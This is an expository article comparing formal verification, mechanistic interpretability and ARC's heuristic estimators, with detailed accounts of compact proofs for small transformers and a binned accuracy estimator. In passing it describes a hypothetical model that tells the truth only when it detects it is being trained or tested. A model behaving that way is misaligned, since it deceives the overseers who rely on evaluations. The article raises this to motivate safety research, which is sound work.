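# Heuristic arguments between formal proofs and mechanistic interpretability

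## Proofs, reverse engineering and heuristic explanations

Heuristic arguments are a proposed way of explaining what a neural network does. Like a mathematical proof, a heuristic argument reasons from the numbers inside the network to a conclusion about its behaviour, but the conclusion is a best estimate that later findings can change. Number theorists have long reasoned this way informally. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, has been trying to make the reasoning precise enough for a computer to apply to networks. The idea borrows from formal verification, which proves that a system has a stated property in every case, and from mechanistic interpretability, which reverse engineers a trained network into algorithms that people can understand.

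A network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score for each possible label. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of constants, adds up the products, and replaces every negative result with zero. Training sets these constants, which are called weights. The numbers a layer passes on are its activations, which vary with the input. Anyone with the network can print out all its weights and activations, but they learn little from doing so. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, gives the example of a language model, GPT-5.6, and a batch of randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure how many problems the model solves by running it, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the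 model works.

So developers test networks, but testing can miss rare failures. If a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs, a tester needs about 1/p random inputs to find one failure. A one-in-a-million failure takes about a million runs to find, and even then the tester has more than one chance in three of seeing nothing. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling with N samples is close to useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. The inputs a model receives in use may also differ from those in the test. ARC worries in particular about a model that behaves well on every training input for a bad reason, for example because it tells the truth only when it detects signs that it is in training.

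ARC aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes watching a model during training, recording the structure that training adds to the weights, and feeding that record to an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated rate of catastrophe. According to *Returning to ARC*, the plan depends on two assumptions: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was. ARC's director thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

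### What a verifier does

Formal verification tries to determine whether a network's output has a given property for every input in an allowed set. A test checks only one input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A verifier searches the whole set for a counterexample. It may find one, show that none can exist, or return "unknown". A sound verifier never certifies a property that does not hold.

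Most verifiers compute bounds layer by layer, where a bound is a limit that the true value cannot fall below (or exceed). Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The second input cancels, so the answer is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges finds that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. It doesn't account for their shared inputs, so its final range is −4 to 4, which is correct but twice as wide as necessary. Better methods track formulas instead of ranges and get this case exactly right, but they use more memory and time.

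None of this requires a person to understand the network, but it is less clear how widely the method can be applied. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems that the organisers set for competing tools in the summer of 2026, and they still call neural network verification an open problem. Many of the problems concern local robustness, which means that a correctly labelled image keeps its label under every sufficiently small change to the pixels. The largest network in the set has 138 million parameters (weights and similar constants). Some problems use vision transformers, image networks that share their basic design with today's language models, but the two classifiers in the benchmark devoted to them have only about 70,000 parameters each because the team that proposed them deliberately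 made them shallow and narrow. A network's inclusion in the set does not mean that the tools can handle one of that size. The set also goes beyond small changes to images, with one group of problems covering ten properties of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft.

Language models are even harder to verify. Suppose the allowed inputs are all texts up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every one. The number of texts multiplies with each added token (a word or piece of a word), so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can look inside the model can avoid trying them all if it finds structure to exploit. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main techniques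 for doing this apply only to small networks so far, but proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

### What interpretability already assumes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look inside the network, but they produce explanations for people to read. They study weights and activations, often with experiments on chosen inputs, and report that a neuron (one of the numbers in a layer) responds to a certain feature, or that a group of neurons carries out a recognisable algorithm. These explanations are usually partial. According to ARC's *Research update*, current techniques also tend to need strong assumptions about how networks represent information, and mostly work only where people can understand the representation.

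A well-known finding from Chris Olah and colleagues concerns two neurons in an image network that both respond to curves. A 5×5 grid of weights connects the one in an earlier layer to the one in a later layer. The natural interpretation is that the later neuron detects curves because the earlier one does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses what it would take to prove this. The later neuron receives signals from many others, so a proof would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" among them, a neuron that responds to the same curves and cancels the earlier neuron's effect. Analysing only the circuit between the two neurons cannot rule this out. Researchers still reasonably accept the interpretation, because nobody has pointed out such a neuron.

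Interpretability therefore already relies on a default assumption that nothing unseen cancels what the researcher has found. The assumption stays informal, and no rule says how far a conclusion should move if someone does find a cancelling neuron. ARC wants such a rule. (Proof and interpretability can also join forces more directly, as in work by Jason Gross and colleagues, who used a reverse-engineered network to shorten proofs about it.)

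### Estimates that arguments can change

No known pattern makes one decimal digit of pi more common than another, so the obvious estimate for the share of zeros is 1/10. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that might make zeros more or less common, and ARC lists this among the problems that mathematicians consider out of reach. The estimate only has to reflect patterns that someone has pointed out, and here there are none. It is defeasible, meaning that it can be revised if someone points out further structure. A heuristic explanation of a network is a defeasible estimate of the same kind, deduced from the weights. ARC thinks that proofs will be impractical for large networks, and hopes that a thorough search for structure can replace covering every possibility.

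The formal version is an algorithm called a heuristic estimator, written G(Y | π), where Y is a precisely defined quantity, such as a network's average error, and π is an argument about Y (not the number pi). The output is an estimate of Y in light of π. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the intended behaviour with a toy problem, in which Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no argument, each of the twenty digits should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. Given a calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second calculation, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

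A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and it establishes nothing about the statement unless the proof is valid, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number. Neither program searches for arguments, so the quality of an estimate is limited by the arguments supplied. If π proves that Y lies between two values, the estimate G(Y | π) should lie between them too.

The presumption of independence fills the gaps between arguments. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimator treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages: E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The main example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is about prime numbers. Roughly one number in ten around 10,000 is prime, so the estimated chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is about one in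 a hundred. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to zero. For x and x + 2, the same consideration raises the estimate, because if x is odd, x + 2 is odd too and so more likely to be prime. Among large numbers, all the known corrections together raise the estimate for x and x + 2 by about 30%.

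The rule can also be applied to a computation step by step, as it would be to a network. Christiano and his co-authors describe a small circuit with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Near the end, two gates each output 1 in 3/8 of cases, and the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of those two does. If the two gates were independent, the final output would be 1 in 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 of cases, or about 47%. The true figure is 2/8, or 25%, because the two gates share an input and therefore tend to agree. An argument π that included this correlation would correct the estimate. The simple verifier described earlier also did not track shared inputs, but it allowed for the worst possible relation between its two quantities, whereas the presumption of independence assumes there is none.

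For rare events, a heuristic estimate can require far fewer runs than sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analyst has learned from the structure of the model and its inputs that the three are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating that by direct sampling would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. If the analyst were wrong about independence and one hidden cause triggered all three conditions at once, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

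A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. In the square-root example, the first calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78. Christiano and colleagues accepted in 2022 that this will sometimes happen by chance even to an ideal estimator, and that someone who deliberately chooses misleading arguments will usually succeed in misleading it. They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no algorithm with all six.

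| | Formal verification | Mechanistic interpretability | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Weights, a set of inputs, an exact property | Weights, activations, experiments | Weights, an exact quantity, an argument about structure |
| Puts out | A proof, a counterexample or "unknown" | A partial account in human terms | A number, as a best estimate |
| Who or what must understand it | A computer | People | A computer |
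| What can overturn it | Nothing, if the proof is correct | A relevant part that nobody examined | Structure that nobody pointed out |

The third row matters a good deal to ARC. An explanation of a network could be as large and unreadable as the network, so long as an algorithm can use it. ARC describes its goal as "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most interpretability research seeks partial, human understanding. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding any explanation should be easier than finding one that a person can follow. It also concedes that ARC's plan still needs solutions to some of the core problems that interpretability researchers are working on.

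### Deduction from structure, induction from samples

An average over random samples is also a revisable estimate, and Christiano and colleagues admit that it meets their bare definition of a heuristic estimator. But sampling is inductive, since it involves observing some outputs and inferring that the rest are similar. ARC is interested in the narrower class of deductive estimators, which work forward from the network's structure to its outputs.

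An example from ARC shows how far sampling and deductive estimators can diverge. A network takes in strings of n bits, and a crude first argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator now returns 1, while a deductive estimator returns 100/2^n, because it updates only the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. For n = 20 that is about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, the deductive estimate stays far too low until someone supplies an argument that explains the regularity. ARC believes that a short explanation exists in every such case, and much of its programme depends on that belief.

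Christiano and his co-authors grant that sampling is more convincing on a question like this one, because a thousand agreeing samples leave no room for an overlooked consideration. They object that the samples show there is a reason for the result without showing what it is. The sample average would be the same if someone had made the circuit unreadable without changing its outputs. Knowing the reason matters when it affects what happens next, as it does with a model that behaves well only while being tested.

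ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it avoids the inductive step of assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole network or in any component of it. This is a working rule, and ARC acknowledges that it has no clear definition of the word. An estimator may still choose at random which parts to examine closely. The rule applies only to the network, so ARC accepts using samples to learn facts about the world that can't be found by studying the weights, such as how often users ask for homework help. ARC's reason is that training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world in that way.

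## Compact proofs: using an understood network to guarantee its accuracy

A network small enough to check completely is the easiest place to test whether an interpretation can shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran such a test, with funding from ARC, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them and measure its exact accuracy. Each model saw 384,000 random sequences in training, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and on average the models answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly. A compact proof would guarantee an accuracy near that figure with far less computation than running the model on every input.

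### How the models find the largest number

Each input number is a token. The models have a single layer, with one attention head and no multilayer perceptron. The head gives each of the four tokens a score. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average what the four tokens contribute. The result is 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest logit.

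With so few parts, the computation splits into three paths. The QK circuit sets the attention weights. The OV circuit determines what a token adds to the logits when it receives attention. The direct path carries the last token to the output, bypassing the head.

When the team multiplied out the weights along each path, they found a simple algorithm. A token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in its value, almost regardless of which token comes last. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each step multiplies the attention by about 3.4, and a token four below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention as the largest. The OV circuit then copies the attended token by raising its logit more than any other. Copying fails for tokens below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The order of the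 numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed at about 99.9% when the team set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero.

This is an ordinary piece of mechanistic interpretability, and it makes the high accuracy unsurprising. It does not yet guarantee any level of accuracy, because it leaves out many small terms in the weights that could, in principle, add up to a wrong answer.

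### The form of the proofs

Each proof combines a program, C, with a mathematical argument, Q. C takes in a model's weights and computes a number, and Q shows that, for any weights in this architecture, that number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. The whole proof consists of Q and a record of running C on the trained weights. That record is much longer than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C.

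A program that always returns 0 satisfies these rules and is useless. A program that runs the model on every input also satisfies them, and returns the exact accuracy at great cost. Interpretation comes in when someone designs a program between these extremes. Since Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken interpretation can't lead to a false guarantee, only to a low one. (Q does assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, and the team left that gap for later work.)

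Researchers often test an interpretation by ablation. They remove the parts of the network it leaves out, for example by setting them to zero, and check that the behaviour survives. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt the model's performance most, among those that occur on some input. If the model still gives the right answer, the unexplained parts cannot have been essential to it. Finding the exact worst case could take too long, so C often uses an even worse combination of values that no real input produces but that is easy to compute.

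### From brute force to cheaper proofs

Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Each number added to the input multiplies that count by more than 64.

The team's "cubic" proof replaces most of these inputs with a small set of "pure sequences", which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the model answers 12, 40, 55, 20 correctly if it answers correctly both when 12 and 40 are replaced by two 12s and when they are replaced by two 40s, with the tokens in the worst order each time. This is because attention produces a weighted average, and a mixture of two distracting tokens cannot do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

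An average is worst when all the weight falls on the most harmful token. A proof that allowed for this case would guarantee an accuracy of 0%, since a model that puts no attention on the largest number will answer incorrectly. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out which weightings softmax can produce, and showed that the worst weightings in a slightly larger set always correspond to pure sequences. The number of operations then grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

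Compact proofs save more computation when inputs are longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which the team estimates is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

For its length to grow more slowly than cubically, a proof can't examine every combination of three tokens. The team used the fact that attention grows with token size. They chose a gap for each case, typically between 1 and 5, and grouped all tokens at least that far below the largest. C then checks one hypothetical worst-case token in place of the whole group. This token has the most distracting attention score of any member and the most harmful effect on the logits, even if no single token has both. C counts any sequence with another token inside the gap as a failure, which alone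 rules out about 6.9% of sequences in the model the team studied most closely. Finding good gaps took longer than brute force in the team's unoptimised code, but proof length includes only the computation needed to check them.

These proofs, which take less compute, also add up worst cases from different parts of the model, even though those worst cases may not be able to occur together. A "mean+diff" trick removes much of this inconsistency. Suppose C must find the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only go through two variables at a time. Let f be 10 or 11 when y = A and 0 or 1 when y = B, depending on x. Let g be 0 or 1 when y = A and 10 or 11 when y = B, depending on z.

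- Separate minimums give 0 + 0 = 0, which is impossible, because f needs y = B and g needs y = A.
- Averaging f over x gives 10.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the lowest sum with g is 10.5. Subtracting 0.5, the most that f falls below its average, gives 10, the true minimum.

In the proofs, y is a wrong answer that might score higher than the right one. Without the trick, C can treat the direct path as favouring one wrong answer and the attention head as favouring another, and add the two effects. The trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

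| Proof | What it uses from the interpretation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Three separate paths; order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention grows with token size | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | The same | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | One pattern dominates the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
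| Quadratic attention | Each attention matrix simplified separately | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The last four proofs take about the same amount of compute, partly because they all still multiply out the OV circuit in full. The team knew that this circuit copies tokens but not how its matrices combine to do so, and they found no way to bound it with less compute.

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues built 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic ones. The sub-cubic strategies combine ten ways of bounding the attention error with five treatments of the direct path, each with and without mean+diff.

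To compare how much understanding the strategies use, the team counted each one's unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure the proof relies on exists. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 dimensions. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 and the sub-cubic proofs 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained, which the team calls a suggestive correlation. The correlation is weaker evidence than 102 separate tests would be, since nearly all the strategies are variations on one design.

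Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee also tends to be tighter for models to which the interpretation is more faithful. The attention scores form a 64×64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token that might receive attention. One simple pattern, in which scores rise with token size, is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Some proofs keep only that pattern and bound the rest. The guarantee tends to be tighter for models in which the pattern is more dominant, but the clearest such trend accounts for only about 41% of the variation between models.

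Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding give worse guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A proof that relies more on a simplified description of the model discards more detail, and it must allow for the worst case in everything it discards.

### How small errors become large ones

The "quadratic attention" proofs are the clearest example of this. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying them together, the proofs split each matrix into a few strong patterns and a small remainder. Combining the patterns exactly takes little computation. The product of the four remainders is an error term, and C must bound how far it can shift one token's score relative to another's.

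In the model the team studied most closely, the largest such shift is less than 1.85. Moving up one token raises the score by about 7 on this scale (the 1.24 given earlier is the same quantity after the model rescales it), so the actual error is about a quarter of that increase and does little harm.

Methods that bound the error without multiplying the matrices give very different limits. One method finds the largest factor by which each of the four remainders can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors, which gives a limit of about 43. Another uses the overall size of each remainder's entries, which takes less computation but gives a limit of 2,732. The full difference in score between token 0 and token 63 is only about 440, so an error of 2,732 could reverse any preference the model has, and the guarantee becomes trivial. A more careful method lowers the limit to 97 in time proportional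 to the number of weights. That is enough to guarantee about 30% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time.

The bounds are loose because they assume that each remainder lines up with the next in the most damaging way. The remainders mostly don't line up this way in the trained model, but the team had no short argument for why. They look like random noise, and when the team replaced their entries with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest shift averaged 1.31. Treating the remainders as noise thus predicts roughly the right size of error, while the worst-case limits are 20 to 1,500 times too high. The remainders do have some structure, since the actual shift is about four standard deviations above the random average and the errors tend to be larger for larger tokens.

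Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case heuristic ones, the approach ARC favours.

The study leaves open whether compact proofs would work on a large model. Its networks have one layer and no multilayer perceptron, and they solve a task that one line of ordinary code could do. The team also learned nothing substantially new from the proofs about how the models work. Gross and colleagues argue that scaling is hard mostly because large networks are difficult to understand faithfully, a problem interpretability researchers face whether or not they want proofs.

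### Later compact proofs

Two follow-up projects co-authored by Gross dealt with the missing multilayer perceptron. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, a network has to output the one that has the same effect as applying them one after the other. Two earlier teams had reverse engineered such networks and come to different conclusions about the algorithm.

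Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, including a symmetry that makes it possible to check an idealised version of the network with a single run. Their program builds the idealised network from the explanation and computes how far the correct answer leads the runner-up. It then bounds how much the real network can differ from the idealised one. Wherever the lead exceeds this bound, the real network must also be right.

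For 45% of the networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it called for. The attempt at a proof therefore led to a discovery, which had not happened in the study of the largest-number models. One of the two earlier explanations, translated into a proof in the same way, guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, since that explanation is partly right and their translation may have been needlessly pessimistic. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound only weak evidence against it.

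Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of the multilayer perceptron in such models, but not how it computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a rectangle, and the sum is close to the exact area under a curve.

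They used this to bound the error of the approximation for all inputs at once, without running any of them. In their main model, the actual relative error is between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on which of four wave frequencies the neurons handle, while the bounds are between 0.48 and 0.70. A bound below 1 shows that the interpretation has captured something, but these bounds are still more than ten times the actual error. The researchers attribute this gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. Rectangles that are too crowded in one region partly compensate for sparse ones next to it, and they knew no efficient way to account for that in the bound. The result also covers only the perceptron's approximation, whereas the other two studies bound the accuracy of whole models.

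More recent work tries to reduce the human effort that interpretation requires. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving compact proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a model's activations using features that several layers share. The paper does not yet construct the formal proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification in the search for circuits, aiming to find them automatically and with provable guarantees.

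## Why ARC replaces worst-case bounds with estimates

When the results on the largest-number models came out in 2024, ARC concluded from them that provable guarantees for large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal. The difficulty comes mostly from parts of a network that contribute nothing to the behaviour in question. A proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, including incidental ones. Each incidental interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for all of them.

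A worst-case bound can be far too loose even for a simple sum. Suppose the model answers correctly as long as one large number, which researchers understand, outweighs the total of 10,000 small errors, each either +e or −e. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000e, and a proof that uses no further information about them must allow for this. If their signs are independent, like coin flips, most of them cancel. The variance of the total is then 10,000e², so its typical size is the square root of that, 100e, and it exceeds 500e less than once in a million cases. If the large number is 1,000e, the errors will almost never change the answer, but the proof can't guarantee a correct one. The looseness can also multiply across layers, so if three layers in a row each made the bound 100 times too loose, the final bound would be a million times too loose.

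A computer could add up the errors on a single input, but the errors change from input to input, so a proof that covers every input needs a reason why they keep cancelling. Often the only reason is that no structure makes them reinforce each other, and ARC points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove in any field. One of its examples is the Collatz conjecture. A Collatz sequence can start at any positive whole number. Each even number is followed by half of it, and each odd number by three times it plus 1. The conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. A simple informal argument supports it. On average, two halvings follow each tripling, so the numbers tend to shrink by about a quarter from one odd number to the next. A proof would have to rule out every sequence that departs from this average enough never to reach 1, and for some natural generalisations of the problem no algorithm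 can settle every case. ARC's estimates therefore presume that there is no structure until someone points some out.

### Finding a proof, checking it and getting a useful bound

ARC objects to proofs because they are long and guarantee little. AI has made a great difference to a separate problem, the difficulty of finding proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released three results from a related project, all with Lean-verified proofs, but he held back another because its verification had not finished.

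Checking can be slow even when the proof is routine. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross recalled a proof about software from his doctoral research that would have taken more than 4,000 millennia to check, almost entirely because the checking tools were inefficient. The time needed to check a brute-force proof is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of data points. Gross would like it to grow with their sum instead. For a billion of each, that would mean two billion steps rather than a billion billion.

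A proof can be easy to find and quick to check but still guarantee very little. For example, the proofs that took little compute to check guaranteed only about 30% accuracy for models that are almost always right.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something behaves as if it had no structure. In November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge used his company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. Earlier that year, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* used a closely related example. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, gets −1. To estimate the average value up to 2^30, about a billion, ARC presumes that +1 and −1 are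 equally common and that the values are unrelated, so its estimate is zero.

Mathematicians had already proved the first assumption, and ARC noted that the second was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total of the first N values grows barely faster than the square root of N, much as it would for coin flips. The values can't be fully independent, because doubling a number always flips its value. So the cancellation ARC presumed was unproved when it wrote, but now follows from a theorem.

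This does not by itself shorten proofs about a particular network. A fact about the primes has to be proved only once, but every training run produces new weights, and a theorem about primes doesn't show whether those weights cancel. A general theorem about random weights would apply only if someone first checked that this network's weights meet its conditions, and that check could take as much computation as the calculation it was supposed to replace.

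A better prover also can't help when no short proof exists. Gabriel Wu (a former visiting researcher at ARC, not the Wu who studied group operations) gives an example from logic in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025). Some logical formulas are false for every setting of their variables. Unless a widely believed conjecture is wrong, no method can prove this for all such formulas while keeping the proofs reasonably short as the formulas grow.

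AI may still help shorten some proofs. For example, it might find the short argument about copying that Gross's team lacked, which could shorten proofs for every model of that design. It is much less clear that a short argument exists for the noise.

### Changing the network to suit the proof

Gross accepts much of ARC's diagnosis. He told Filan that essentially all of the computation in his group's proofs deals with error terms. He compared the task to explaining how a person grows while also having to show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison. But he had not found any fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, and he proposed several ways to make scaling easier.

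Some noise serves no purpose anywhere in the network, and further training could suppress it. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, so training can't simply remove it. For this second kind, Gross suggests derandomisation, which means replacing something that works by chance with something designed to work. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But confirming this for 10,000 directions means comparing about 50 million pairs, and Gross thinks a much faster check would require solving open problems in computer science. If the network instead used directions chosen by a formula, the formula could limit how much any two overlap.

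Gross also wants to use crosscoders to automate proof writing. The proof would start by treating the crosscoder's description of the model as exact and then bound the error in that description. It would check pairs of features instead of running the whole model on every data point, so the main computation would grow with the square of the number of features. In the interview, Gross and Filan tried to work out whether this would take less computation than brute force for a language model, but left the question open.

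*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which Gross co-wrote, shows how far the plan had got by June 2026. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can amplify it, then adds new errors, including one for interactions between features. The researchers tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron, which left a lot of room for interaction. Penalising interactions during crosscoder training raised that share to 80% and increased the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's activations by only about 20%. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for single perceptron layers, but the errors for the whole model were still too large to guarantee anything.

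When Filan asked whether to expect compact proofs about models such as GPT-4, Gross answered that realistically there would be none unless developers were willing to retrain a model to make proofs about it easier. For the most critical systems, he would rather have an AI write a simpler program to do the job and then prove things about that program.

Gross is also open to estimates. He and his colleagues had suggested typical-case heuristic guarantees as a possible answer to structureless noise, and in the interview he described combining proofs for the structured parts of a network with probabilistic estimates for the rest. Filan proposed computing a few randomly chosen entries of a large matrix product and, if they were all small, inferring that the others are small too. Gross thought this was a great approach but had not tried it. The inference would break ARC's rule against assuming that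 unseen parts resemble seen ones, since an entry that nobody computed could be large.

### An estimate for a largest-number model

While visiting ARC, Wu built an estimator that follows the rule (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*, 2024). His model has one layer and one attention head, like those of Gross and colleagues, but it takes ten different numbers between 1 and 64. That allows about 5.5 × 10^17 inputs, far too many to run. The estimator uses the weights to estimate the average probability the model gives to the right answer.

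The estimation method tracks how each quantity in the model varies across inputs. It divides the possible values into ten equally likely bins and keeps only the average of each bin. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of bin averages, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins.

In a simplified example with two bins, one quantity has bins at 1 and 3 and another has bins at 10 and 20. The possible sums are 11, 13, 21 and 23, which the estimator stores as bins at 12 and 22. If the first quantity were high whenever the second was low, the correct bins would be 13 and 21. The average is 17 either way, but the spread differs, which can change the average after a later step such as softmax.

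Wu's estimator fixes the largest number and then works through the model:

1. **Attention scores.** It multiplies out the weight matrices, which gives a table of every possible score. The distributions at this step are exact, apart from the rounding into bins.
2. **Attention weights.** To apply softmax, the estimator treats the ten scores as independent once it has fixed the last number in the input. This can't be quite right, because the ten numbers all have to differ. It then averages over the possible last numbers.
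3. **Logits.** Each logit is the sum of what the largest number contributes, what the other nine contribute, what the last number adds through the direct path, and a constant. The estimator treats these as independent. It also treats the attention a token receives as independent of what the token adds to the logit, although larger tokens get more attention.
4. **Probability of the right answer.** The estimator puts the logits through a second softmax in the same way and takes the average.

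It repeats this for each possible largest number and weights each result by how often that number is the largest. For example, 64 is the largest number in 10/64 of the inputs, or about 16%.

The calculation takes about three seconds. For a model that Wu had trained for longer than it needed, the estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. The match looks less impressive in terms of errors, because the estimated error rate of 0.00008 is about a fifth below the true rate of 0.00010. Wu then made 100 noisy copies of the model by adding random noise to every parameter, and measured each copy's accuracy on 10,000 random inputs. On average, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimates, so the coarse bins may explain some of the excess. Wu had not used the estimator's performance to decide how to modify it, so the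 results are unlikely to come from tuning.

As ARC says, these estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds in the compact proofs, but the two projects differ in too many ways to compare directly.

| | Cubic proof | Ten-bin estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Four numbers, repeats allowed | Ten numbers, all different |
| Meaning of accuracy | Share of inputs on which the right answer has the highest logit | Average probability given to the right answer |
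| Models | 151 separately trained models | One trained model and 100 noisy copies |
| Result | At least 95.3%, on average | 0.99992 against 0.99990; about 2.5 points too high on the noisy copies |
| Can the result exceed the true accuracy? | No | Yes |

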